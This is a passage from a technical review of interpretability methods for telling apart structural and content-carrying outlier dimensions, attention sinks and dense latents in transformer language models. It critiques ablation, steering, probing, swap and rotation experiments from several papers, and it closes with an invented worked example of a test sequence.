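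For their first evidence, they set each dimension to zero at every layer and recorded the accuracy. Zeroing the dimension whose loss did the most harm in each subject lowered Gemma's average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 73.3% to 22.0%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so Qwen had probably stopped producing usable answers. Such a collapse is weak evidence that the dimension held knowledge of the subject.

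Roh and colleagues ran a better control for this purpose. They ranked dimensions by average magnitude separately for each subject, then compared zeroing a dimension from the subject's own list with zeroing the dimension at the same rank in another subject's list.

| Rank of the zeroed dimension | Loss of accuracy, own subject's list | Loss of accuracy, another subject's list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.37 points | 1.89 points |
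| 10 | 3.37 points | 1.75 points |
| 15 | 1.16 points | 0.74 points |
| 20 | 1.09 points | 0.21 points |

At ranks 5 and 10, zeroing a dimension chosen for the wrong subject does about half as much damage as zeroing one chosen for the right subject. The remaining damage, around 1.5 points, could be specific to the subject, which is modest evidence that these dimensions carry information about the kind of text. But because the test sets the dimension to zero, the extra damage could occur because the dimension's constant is larger in that subject, not because the model uses any information from it.

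They also looked at which tokens have the highest values in each dimension. Dimension 334 comes first in both biology and mathematics, and they describe it as a marker of topic and subject. Some of its values, averaged over layers, are:

| Token | Value in dimension 334 |
|---|---|
| BOS token, all four example prompts | 2,043.9 |
| "biology" | 147.3 |
| "mathematics" | 146.6 |
| "school" | 131.3 |
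| "the", in a question about lipids | 120.8 |
| "questions" | 118.0 |

The dimension's value at the BOS token can't depend on the text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The dimension is large at all ordinary tokens, and only about a quarter larger on a topic word than on "questions". That difference may well mark words that matter to the topic, but "biology" and "mathematics" get nearly the same value, so the value does not show which subject the text is about.

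Dimension 334 is still a plausible example of one coordinate with two roles, since it has a fixed spike at the BOS token and smaller values at other tokens that vary with the words. Zeroing it at every token removes both the spike and this variation. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations in the base version of Gemma-2-2B to their means without harming its predictions, which suggests that the spike is structural. However, they did not change the activations at ordinary tokens.

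Other dimensions on the list respond to more specific words. In biology questions, dimension 2106 is highest on tokens such as "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol", and its variance is 80.5 in biology texts against 33.5 in mathematics texts. This pattern is better evidence of content than the dimension's size is. Of the 100 tokens with the highest values in the biology questions, 73% were biology terms, but this is weaker evidence because biology questions contain many biology terms anyway. The 73% should be compared with the share of biology terms among all tokens in those questions. Roh and colleagues also had a language model sort the tokens and told it to prefer the subject's categories over general ones, which would also raise the figure.

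Looking at a dimension's highest values can also mislead. Dimension 1046 is supposed to specialise in numbers and symbols. In a question about a triangle, its ten highest values run from 0.4 down to −6.3, and several are at digits. All the other tokens must have values below −6.3. The dimension may still distinguish numbers from words by being less negative at numbers, but it does not activate for them.

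The final piece of evidence is steering. For each subject, Roh and colleagues built a difference-in-means steering vector $\mathbf{v}$, pointing from questions the model had got wrong to questions it had answered correctly, and added part of it during new questions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{m} \odot \mathbf{v})$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 for the $k$ largest dimensions and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Accuracy in Gemma-2-2B rose by 3.09 points on average with the mask and by 1.51 points without it. The masked version did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5, and the same in 18. It also did better than the unmasked version in four other models.

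Much of that gap comes from how they chose the settings. For each subject, they report the best score on the test questions themselves, after trying ten strengths without the mask and fifty combinations of strength and $k$ with it. Trying more settings tends to give a higher best score even if the edit is useless. With 50 questions, one extra right answer is worth 2 points. If a useless setting is equally likely to lose one right answer, change nothing or gain one, the chance that at least one of ten independent settings shows a gain is $1 - (2/3)^{10}$, or 98%. Real settings resemble one another, so the effect of picking the best is smaller, but it still favours the method with more settings.

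When Roh and colleagues fixed $k$ for all subjects, the advantage shrank.

| Dimensions steered | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 points |
| 200 | 1.61 points |
| 300 | 1.86 points |
| 400 | 1.86 points |
| 500 | 2.07 points |
| All 2,304 | 1.51 points |

Steering the 100 largest dimensions works about as well as steering all of them, even though they make up only 4% of the vector. But the subject tests include no comparison with 100 random dimensions. In a separate test on refusals, random dimensions worked much less well than the largest ones, but edits to random dimensions are probably also smaller. A fair control for the subject tests would edit random dimensions and scale that edit up to the same length as the edit to the largest ones.

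Prompt length could also be a confound, as in the earlier calculation about steering vectors. If the averages include the BOS token and the model gets longer questions wrong more often, the difference in dimension 334 would partly reflect question length.

Even a clean steering result would show only that the model responds to a change in these dimensions, not that it normally stores knowledge of biology there. Still, Deng and colleagues' removal of 24 dominant directions independently supports the idea that large components of Gemma-2-2B carry some topic information, although neither result isolates what a single coordinate contributes.

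Roh and colleagues also say that *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, a 2023 paper by Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, treats outlier dimensions as linear classifiers for a task. A linear classifier on one coordinate gives one answer when the value is above a threshold and another when it is below. If it sorts texts correctly, the coordinate must vary with the text in a way that matters to the task. This is stronger evidence of content than a large value or a large drop in accuracy. It does not show that the model uses the coordinate, or that the coordinate would separate the answers to a different task.

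### Tags that sinks attach to other tokens

A sink could also carry content by marking the tokens that attend to it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) call this "catch, tag, and release" in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the attention head copies part of the sink's vector into each of them, and later layers can use this shared tag to treat them as a group.

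They show that this can work with a network of two attention layers that averages the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 3, 8, separator, 4, 6, the right answer is 5. Each number enters as two coordinates, the number itself and a tag of −1. The separator enters as 0 and a tag of $-s$, where $s$ is very large.

In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For the token 4, the score with the separator is $4 \times 0 + (-1)(-s) = s$, while the score with another number $x$ is $4x + 1$. Tokens 4 and 6 therefore attend almost entirely to the separator. The head ignores the number coordinate and flips the sign of the tag, so it adds $s$ to the tags of 4 and 6. Tokens 3 and 8 come before the separator and cannot attend to it, so their tags end up at about zero, and the separator's own tag cancels out. In the second layer, the last token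 attends equally to every token with a large tag and averages their numbers, which gives 5.

The tag coordinate has by far the highest energy in this network, and it is a content dimension because its value depends on where the separator is in the text. If we froze it at its average over the five tokens, the last token would attend to all of them equally and the network would output $(3 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 6)/5 = 4.2$. A test based only on huge values and an attention sink would classify this coordinate as structural.

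The paper's abstract claims that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism, but its theorem proves only that at least one set of weights solves the task this way, which doesn't rule out other solutions. The NeurIPS version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), makes the weaker claim that the mechanism can solve such a task and emerges when a network is trained on it.

In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs formed two clusters, which tagged each token by the sink it attended to, and a similar grouping was visible in the residual stream at layer 17. The tags could therefore persist through 14 layers, but this doesn't show that later layers use them. Tokens near the same sink may also be alike because they come from the same part of the text.

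To test whether the tags matter, they compressed the model by half with three methods. One of them, OATS, stores part of each weight matrix in a compact form that preserves its dominant directions, and it kept sinks that the other two lost. All three versions did about equally well on MMLU questions without worked examples. As the prompt included more examples, up to five, the OATS version began to outperform the other two, one of which did not improve at all. Tags that separate one example from the next could explain this. But removing half of a model's weights damages much besides its sinks, so the result is only weak evidence about the tags.

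The NeurIPS version adds probing experiments and reports that tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. If so, this information is about the particular text and is unrelated to keeping attention stable. However, a probe can only show that the information is present. The tag is also a direction shared by the vectors, and that direction could be spread over many coordinates.

The tagging account seems to conflict with the finding that sinks have value vectors close to zero, because such a sink would have nothing to copy to other tokens and so could not tag them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each description fits different sinks. The first token would absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere, while later sinks, whose positions depend on the text's content, would do the tagging. If so, researchers would need to test later sinks separately.

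### Directions that are nearly always active

Some of the clearest evidence of content comes from sparse autoencoders. Their features, called latents, should each be active at only a few tokens, but some are active at 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers disagreed about whether these dense latents are flaws of the method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied them, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

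Researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. So the dense latents reflect something in the model's own residual stream. Many also come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which suggests that each pair represents the two ends of a single scale.

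A dense latent differs from a high-energy dimension. It is a direction defined by how often it is active, and it may be active at many tokens without ever being large. But some dense latents do lie along high-energy directions. One pair mostly reproduces the first principal component, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not readily interpret the pair.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could test the functions of other latents. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track the main topics of a text, and those topics vary from one text to the next. In one text, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents tracked healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model along such directions and asked another language model which of the two topics each continuation was closer to.

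For the casino pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when its examples of the two topics came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The steering therefore pushed the model towards a topic specific to this text, not one that the direction represents in every text. A probe trained across many texts to find "the healthcare direction" would miss this kind of content, and so would a list of the tokens with the highest values. The directions may still encode some general property that is hard to describe.

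Near the output, another group of latents is unusually concentrated in the ten directions to which the unembedding matrix responds least. Those directions have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, yet ablating one pair of these latents made the predictions noticeably more certain. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the divisor of the final normalisation fixed. These latents seem to lengthen the residual vector, so that normalisation shrinks all the logits and spreads probability over more tokens. The pair's combined activity also closely tracked the model's uncertainty.

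This resembles dimension 275 in the small model described earlier, whose value also varies with uncertainty, and it complicates the idea that anything acting through normalisation is structural. Like a sink dimension, the direction works by changing the scale, but its value differs from one prediction to the next and affects the output, so it carries content. That content is the model's uncertainty at that point in the text, not the text's subject matter.

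Other dense latents track a token's distance from the start of its sentence or paragraph, the difference between content words and function words, or the first letter of the next token. The letter latents are dense only in the final layer, layer 25, where they make up about a fifth of the dense latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain less than half of all the dense latents and suspect that some are only mixtures of sparser features. Their results make it likely that persistent signals in the residual stream can carry content, but they do not identify any individual high-energy coordinate that does.

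### A different picture in image models

Findings about large values may not transfer from text to images. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* describes the channels with the largest values in diffusion transformers as the main carriers of an image's semantic information. In Wu and Summa's experiment, however, blocking the strongest attention sinks barely affected how well the images matched the prompt.

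The two results are compatible because one concerns channels and the other concerns tokens. A channel is one coordinate across the whole image, so its value can vary from place to place and outline where things are. Wu and Summa blocked attention to particular tokens rather than intervening on channels. Their scores also measured agreement with the prompt, which leaves much of an image's content unspecified. Two images of "a dog on a beach" can match the prompt equally well with the dog in different places, so a channel that determined the dog's position would seem to carry no content by that measure.

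## Which tests separate the two roles better than zeroing?

Zeroing a dimension removes both its mean and its variation. Fixing it at its mean removes only the variation, but the resulting damage doesn't show what information the variation carried. Better tests change a dimension's information while keeping its usual size, or keep the sink and remove something else. Each test is useful only if it should give different results for a structural dimension and a content dimension.

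### Swapping values between two texts

In an interchange test, researchers run the model on two texts, then rerun it on one of them (the recipient) with a dimension's value taken from the other (the donor). A structural dimension has nearly the same value in both texts, so the output should hardly change. If the dimension carries content, the output should move towards what the model predicts for the donor.

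To measure this, pick one token that fits the recipient and one that fits the donor, and let $g$ be the logit of the donor's token minus the logit of the recipient's. The output has then moved this share of the way to the donor:

$$f = \frac{g_{\text{swap}} - g_{\text{recipient}}}{g_{\text{donor}} - g_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose "Paris" fits the recipient and "Rome" fits the donor, and the gap is −4 on the recipient and 4 on the donor. If the swap changes the recipient's gap from −4 to −2, then $f = 0.25$. Swapping one dimension among thousands will rarely bring $f$ close to 1.

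KL divergence can't replace $f$, because it measures how much the output changed but not in which direction. *Ablate and Rescue* trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams, and copied one stream's values from a donor prompt into a run on another prompt. The model knew the answer to only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the study measured KL divergence instead of checking for the donor's answer. The output was more sensitive to streams 0 and 2 than to streams 1 and 3, but this doesn't show that it followed the donor.

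Interchange also can't test the most common sink, the BOS token. Its vector is the same for every text, so it can't carry content about the text, and swapping its values between texts changes nothing. Comparing zeroing with mean ablation can show whether the model needs that constant value. Interchange is informative at later tokens, and at the first token of models that run without a BOS token. The two swapped values must come from the same kind of token, or the swap may remove or create a spike.

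### When a swap activates an unused pathway

The output can follow the donor through a route that the model never uses on normal text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). It occurs when the swapped direction mixes two components. The first varies with the text but doesn't affect later layers, while the second would affect them but never varies. Swapping along the mixed direction turns variation in the first component into a change in the second.

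Single dimensions can have the same problem. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 in French text and both −1 in English text, and a later layer promotes French words in proportion to $x_1 - x_2$. This difference is always zero, so the model doesn't use either dimension.

| State | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| French text | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English text with $x_1$ from the French text | 1 | −1 | 2 |
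| English text with both from the French text | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping $x_1$ alone makes the output more French, as it would if $x_1$ encoded the input language. Swapping both has no effect, which is the correct result. The paired spikes in LLaMA2-7B keep a nearly fixed ratio, so swapping only one could cause a similar mismatch.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the broader conclusion. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too wide, because even reasonable explanations can meet it. They also argued that the cases found in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. When a model spreads information over many directions, some of it will usually lie in directions the next layer doesn't read. The model may therefore still use a direction even if part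 of it goes unread.

Both sides could accept a narrower test that swaps only the part that later layers read. In the example, that part is $x_1 - x_2$, which is zero in both texts, so the effect disappears. It is harder to tell what later layers read in a deep network. Liu and Chen's study of planted pathways shows that checking individual neurons for abnormal values catches some of these cases and misses others.

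### Reading information with a probe

A probe is easier to run because it needs no intervention. Among tokens of the same kind, a probe that reads the dimension's value should predict some property better than chance if the dimension carries content, but not if it is structural.

With one dimension, the simplest probe is a threshold. If the values for two equally common classes follow bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the best threshold is halfway between the means, and its accuracy is

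$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If the means are 36 in prose and 44 in code, and the standard deviation is 4.5, accuracy is about 81%. Adding 10,000 to every value, or multiplying every value by 1,000, leaves the accuracy at 81%. A probe therefore isn't misled by size, as a ranking by energy or variance is.

But a probe's above-chance accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, part of the variation in LLaMA2-7B's largest spike might well depend on which word comes first. A probe could then recover something about that word, even though the model hardly uses the variation.

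A probe's failure to find anything is weak evidence too, because the researcher has to guess which property to probe for. For instance, a probe would probably miss the topic directions in Gemma-2-2B, which separate different topics in different texts. Probes are most useful for choosing pairs of texts for an interchange test.

### Keeping the sink and removing other directions

Another approach protects the structural part and measures the harm from removing the rest. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, did this in the LLaMA2 models by sorting directions according to how strongly they affect the logits. A singular value decomposition splits the unembedding matrix into

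$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, \mathbf{u}_j \mathbf{v}_j^{\top}$$

The $\mathbf{v}_j$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Moving the normalised vector one unit along $\mathbf{v}_j$ moves the logit vector a distance of $\sigma_j$, so directions with a small $\sigma_j$ have little direct effect on the next token. Cancedda sorted the 5,120 directions of LLaMA2-13B from largest to smallest $\sigma_j$, split them into 20 bands of 256, and called the last band "dark".

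Cancedda found that an early MLP block writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the BOS token, and that attention heads use this vector as a sink. Cancedda places the block in layer 3, counting from zero, which matches where Sun and colleagues (2024) first saw massive activations in the same model. Cancedda had first suspected that models use the dark band as a content band, storing information about distant parts of the text where it would not interfere with the next prediction.

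To protect the sink, Cancedda built a filter that keeps the first $k$ bands and the dark band and deletes everything between them:

$$\Omega_k(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{bands } 1,\dots,k \text{ and } 20} (\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

With $k = 14$, this deletes five bands, or 1,280 directions. Applying it after layer 12 raised the average loss from 2.47 to 2.74 nats on 405 English prompts (13,268 tokens). Filters that deleted the dark band along with other bands did far more damage, particularly just after the layer that writes the sink. Given a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the model continued with sensible facts about grizzlies when the filter removed 10% of the directions but kept the dark band. When a different filter removed parts of the dark band, the model produced strings such as "the 15, the 16, the 15".

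A loss of 2.74 is low only by comparison. Perplexity rose from 11.8 to 15.5, so deleting the directions did make the model's predictions worse. Because the filter sets them to zero, the damage could come from missing constants as well as missing information. Replacing each deleted component with its average at that kind of token would help separate these causes, because it would restore the constants but not the information that varies around them.

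Cancedda's most useful experiment for telling the two roles apart swaps the filtered components with those of another text at the same position and layer, instead of deleting them. The BOS token's vector is the same in both texts, so the sink stayed intact while every other token received values from the other text. If the dark band carried important information about the text, including it in the swap should have raised the loss sharply, but it didn't. The loss did rise sharply when Cancedda filtered only the BOS token. Cancedda concluded that the dark band's main function is to support the attention sink.

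Other tokens can also attract steady attention. They made up about 3% of token-layer combinations (12,236 of 404,748). From around layer 13, their vectors were unusually dark and their keys resembled the BOS token's. In an earlier version of the paper, Cancedda compared the whole vectors and found almost no similarity to the BOS token, so the resemblance is apparently limited to the parts of the vectors that determine the keys. The swap also moved these tokens' dark components to the wrong words, but the loss did not jump, so the exact placement of these extra sinks probably matters much less to the average prediction than the BOS sink does.

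Cancedda notes that the direction at the opposite end of the spectrum, with the largest $\sigma_j$, largely reflects how common each token is, which fits the frequency bias that Macocco and colleagues found in last-layer outlier dimensions. A model may therefore have two persistent signals, one that the unembedding barely responds to and one that it responds to most strongly.

### Scrambling directions without shrinking them

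Zeroing a large value also changes the number by which normalisation divides every other coordinate. A random rotation $R$ avoids this. If $\mathbf{c}$ lists the vector's components along a group of $k$ directions, replacing $\mathbf{c}$ with $R\mathbf{c}$ preserves the length of $\mathbf{c}$ and therefore the length of the whole vector.

This does not make the edit smaller. A random rotation turns $\mathbf{c}$ by about 90 degrees on average, which moves it by roughly $\sqrt{2}$ times its length, while zeroing moves it by exactly its length. The rotation also misplaces any constant that $\mathbf{c}$ contains. To distinguish the two roles, researchers should rotate only the deviation from the mean $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$:

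$$\mathbf{c}' = \bar{\mathbf{c}} + R(\mathbf{c} - \bar{\mathbf{c}})$$

A structural group should tolerate this, while a content group should not.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, rotated $\mathbf{c}$ itself in ten instruction-tuned models. Guda first set aside the unembedding direction of the token the model was about to predict. Principal component analysis of the remainder across many prompts gave the 12 directions along which prompts differ most, called D, and the next 16, called S. The remaining thousands of directions are called F, and the top of F consists of the next 33 to 51 directions by variance.

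A single rotation had little lasting effect. Guda rotated D once, by 102 degrees on average, about an eighth of the way through the network. By the second to last layer, D was 0.2 to 1.7 degrees from its normal direction in the seven models that pass every token through the same MLP blocks. In the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP units, the remaining angle was 1.8 to 4.7 degrees, though it reached 30 degrees in GPT-OSS-120B with the most varied prompts. The rotation changed the next-token distribution by only 0.052 nats on average.

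Guda attributes this recovery to repair by later layers, but the angle would shrink even if no layer responded to the damage. Suppose D has length 1 when the researcher rotates it by 102 degrees, and later layers then add 30 in the normal direction, as they would have without the edit. The final angle is about 1.9 degrees. The original error remains in full, but it is small compared with what later layers added. An early edit can therefore look harmless just because later layers write much more in the same directions.

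To prevent recovery, Guda repeated the same rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the network. The models continued 80 short openings, such as "The submarine had been underwater for three weeks", for 64 tokens each, and Guda compared each continuation with the normal one. "Other content" in the table means the same kind of response with different details.

| Rotated directions | Number | Essentially unchanged | Other content | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
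|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.7% | 49.9% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 10.1% | 77.1% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Top of F | 33–51 | 12.2% | 72.3% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 67.2% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Fastest-changing part of F | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 92.3% |

The first changed token also came earlier for D, at position 1.17 on average, than for S (5.63) or the top of F (6.52), counting the first generated token as 0. Guda gives 22.86 for random directions in a shorter account of the same work. The random group is a weak control because 12 random directions out of thousands usually hold a tiny share of the vector's energy, so rotating them changes the vector much less.

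The kind of change is better evidence than the timing. In one example, the prompt was an unfinished sentence about consciousness, which Llama-8B normally completed. With S rotated, it produced the same first 25 tokens and then went on to the "hard problem" of consciousness. With D rotated, it replied that the question seemed incomplete. Losing a constant that the whole network depends on would more likely produce gibberish, as removing LLaMA2's spikes does. Fluent text of a different kind suggests that D carries information about how to respond, although Guda's rotation also changed D's average value.

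### A changing part and a steady part

The last row of the table comes from splitting F again. Guda recorded F at each step while a model generated text and separated its average over the steps from its changes. The average held between 30% and 82% of F's energy, depending on the model. Guda then found the directions along which F changed most from token to token and rotated those. After the rotation, between 59% and 100% of outputs were incoherent, depending on the model.

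The steady part may include content as well as structure. Guda's average covers only one continuation of one prompt, and the language or topic can stay the same throughout that continuation, so content of this kind would count as steady. A structural dimension, in the sense used here, stays the same across texts, so separating structure from content would require averaging over many prompts as well.

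A second experiment worked like an interchange test with the previous token as the donor. At each step, Guda replaced F with its value from one step earlier. In all ten models, every output had changed by the second generated token. In the two models where Guda also tried older values, from up to five steps back, they did no more harm than values from one step back. Copying the steady part from one step to the next changes little, so the damage probably came from the changing part. Guda points out that the edit replaced all of F, and that a direct test would freeze only one of the two parts.

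The 92.3% also depends on how large the edit was. The rotation covered 64 directions in nine of the models, compared with 12 in the random control. The top of F is a better comparison because it has about 45 directions and 23% to 31% of F's energy. Rotating it produced incoherent text only 9.0% of the time. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter, though an edit matched in size would show this more clearly.

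Guda also compared halving F with shuffling its coordinates and giving them random signs, which preserves its length. Halving changed the output by 0.047 nats and shuffling by 2.846, and Guda concludes that direction matters much more than length. But shuffling moves F nearly three times as far as halving does, and normalisation probably cancels much of the halving, because F makes up most of the vector. Values that hardly vary between prompts also mostly fall outside D and S, so a large constant in an outlier dimension would usually be in F. Shuffling would move that constant into a dimension where later layers never normally receive it, so the test can't show whether the output changed because information was lost or because a constant was misplaced.

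Guda also acknowledges that the groups divide a continuum and don't correspond to separate parts of the model, and that the interventions don't identify which attention heads or neurons are responsible. Guda notes, too, not having tested whether starting from a different direction, such as another token's, would give the same ordering of groups.

For a single dimension, the only rotations are leaving the value alone and flipping its sign, which would turn a constant of 100 into −100. Flipping only the deviation from the mean $\mu$ replaces $x$ with $2\mu - x$, which preserves both mean and variance. If the mean is 100, for example, 103 becomes 97. This mirror test should do no harm if the dimension is structural, but if the dimension carries content, the test reverses the information and should do more harm than fixing the value at its mean.

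### Restoring one part after removing two

Geneticists often disable a gene and then restore it, to confirm that the gene caused the change they saw. *Ablate and Rescue* applies this idea to the four-stream model. The researchers zeroed two streams, $i$ and $j$, restored stream $i$ to its original values, and calculated how much of the damage disappeared:

$$\text{Recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{only } j \text{ zeroed})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{both zeroed})}$$

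Restoring either stream alone should recover nearly everything if the two hold copies of the same information, but should help little if the model needs both.

For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 recovered 81% on average and restoring stream 2 recovered 75%, which the paper interprets as redundancy. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 recovered 67%. The two streams in each pair had similar representations, so similarity didn't predict how well one could replace the other.

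Recovery of 75% to 81% is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because KL divergence grows faster than the size of an error. In the earlier example of two language dimensions without a backup, the French word's logit is 2 higher than the English word's. Zeroing one dimension lowers this gap to 0 and gives a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, while zeroing both lowers it to −2 and gives 1.52 nats. Restoring one therefore recovers $1 - 0.33/1.52$, or 78%, although neither dimension can replace the other. With true copies, recovery would be 100%. Measuring the logit gap shows the difference more clearly, because restoring one dimension then recovers 50% of the loss without a backup and 100% with true copies.

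Restoration can also test the two roles. After zeroing a dimension, the researcher restores its mean in one run and its actual value on that text in another. If the dimension is structural, the mean should undo all the damage, but if it carries content, the actual value should undo more of it than the mean does. Restoring the value at a later layer helps show where the model uses it. If restoring it at layer 20 undoes the damage from removing it at layer 5, the blocks in between did not depend on it.

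### Retraining with a substitute for the constant

All these tests apply to one trained model. Researchers can also test whether a large value compensates for something the architecture lacks by adding the missing part and training again. If that is the dimension's only role, the large value should disappear without hurting performance. If the dimension carries content, the retrained model still has to represent that information, although it might use other dimensions and leave the old one looking empty.

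Sun and colleagues (2024) did this for attention sinks. They gave each head an extra key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$, both learned in training and the same for every text. The head's output then becomes

$$\sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + a'\mathbf{v}', \qquad a' = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}'/\sqrt{d_h}}}{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}'/\sqrt{d_h}} + \sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

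where $\mathbf{q}$ is the query, $d_h$ is the head's size, and the weights $a_j$ and $a'$ add up to 1. A head can now send surplus attention to the extra key instead of a token. GPT-2 models trained this way had no massive activations. This is strong evidence that the spikes had been supplying such constants.

Other substitutes give less uniform results. The gates that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026 reduced both the sinks and the largest values. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites an experiment that modified the softmax so that a head's weights could add up to less than 1. This removed the attention sink and left the massive activations in place. So whether a value remains under a particular substitute depends on what the model was using it for.

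Residual sinks persist in GPT-OSS despite its built-in alternative to the attention sink, so they seem to need a different substitute. Qiu and colleagues think these dimensions set the scale of the others, and report that an explicit gate on that scale can take over much of this function without making the model worse. If they are right, residual sinks are structural, but for a different reason than sink dimensions are.

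The two-stream experiment in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* is the main case in which a substitute failed. Its models had a protected stream, which the unembedding reads, and a scratch stream, which blocks could overwrite. Training lightly penalized additions to the protected stream, and one version made this penalty six times stronger. The table shows the models with 290 million parameters. "Dominance" is the largest dimension's average magnitude divided by the median dimension's. "Start concentration" is the largest dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

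| Stream | Dominance | Start concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two streams, protected | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, protected, with the penalty six times stronger | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Two details weaken the paper's conclusion that the outlier must have a function because the model rebuilds it wherever it reads its answer from. First, the standard model's outlier had a start concentration of 1.01, which means it was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so by this measure there was no first-token spike to rebuild. Second, the protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts as an exact copy. The outlier was in dimension 22 of both streams, so the map may have copied it.

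The stronger penalty made the outlier more concentrated instead of removing it, which suggests that something in training favors it. But these measurements only show where values are large. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation in the protected stream would test whether the model needs the outlier. The models with normalised queries and keys reached about the same perplexity with a much weaker outlier, so at this scale its size matters little for prediction.

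### An order for the tests

Suppose a ranking by energy picks out dimension 900 of a model that starts every text with a BOS token. All the numbers here are invented. The dimension's value is 1,800 at the BOS token. At ordinary tokens it averages 36 in prose and 44 in code, with a standard deviation of 4.5 within each. Across the ordinary tokens of a test set that is half prose and half code, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 6. A researcher edits the dimension at one layer and reports KL divergence in nats per token.

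The cheap tests come first, and each rules out an explanation that would otherwise confuse the next.

| Step | Test | Invented result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort tokens by kind and record the mean and spread of each | BOS: always 1,800. Ordinary: 40, spread 6 | No content is possible at BOS, so test the two kinds separately |
| 2 | Set the BOS value to zero | 7.0 | The model needs the constant at BOS |
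| 3 | Set ordinary values to zero, then to 40 | 0.90 and 0.030 | The model needs the constant at ordinary tokens and may use the variation |
| 4 | Change random dimensions by as much as step 3's mean-ablation did | 0.003 | The 0.030 is not just the cost of any edit that large |
| 5 | Repeat the mean-ablation with the normalisation divisor held fixed | 0.029 | The effect does not come from rescaling other dimensions |
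| 6 | Probe ordinary tokens for code or prose | 81% accuracy | The information is present, which suggests pairs for a swap |
| 7 | Put values from code into prose | Output moves 20% of the way to code | The model uses the information |
| 8 | Mirror ordinary values around 40 | 0.12 | Reversing the information does more harm than removing it |
| 9 | Search for dimensions that matter more once 900 is fixed | Dimension 2110 rises from 0.01 to 0.08 | Another dimension partly backs this one up |

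The researcher needs a prediction before running step 7, for example that values from code will raise the logit of a semicolon relative to that of a full stop. If the semicolon's logit minus the full stop's averages −3 in prose and 3 in code, moving 20% of the way from the prose average to the code average gives −1.8. Values from other prose texts should leave the average at about −3, and so should edits of the same size to random dimensions.

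The researcher can check for a dormant pathway by moving the value of dimension 900 from 36 to 44 in steps of 2. Gaps of −3.0, −2.7, −2.4, −2.1 and −1.8 would show a steady response within the normal range. A sudden jump would need further investigation. The researcher should also swap any dimensions that normally rise and fall with dimension 900, since a steady response alone can't rule out the mismatch in the French example.

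The KL divergence of 0.12 in step 8 is consistent with a small, smooth effect. Mirroring moves each value twice as far as setting it to the mean, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so mirroring should give about four times the 0.030 measured when the values are set to the mean.

Given these results, dimension 900 is structural at the BOS token. At ordinary tokens it is both structural and content-carrying, because the model needs a value near 40 and uses departures from 40 to distinguish code from prose. If step 3 had given 0.90 and 0.003, the same as for random edits, the researcher should still have run step 9 before calling the dimension purely structural, because a backup could hide its content role. That check should also include the 99th percentile of the divergence, in case the dimension matters only on a few tokens.

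The sequence excludes retraining because it takes far more compute and tests something different, whether a new model would need the value of 1,800.
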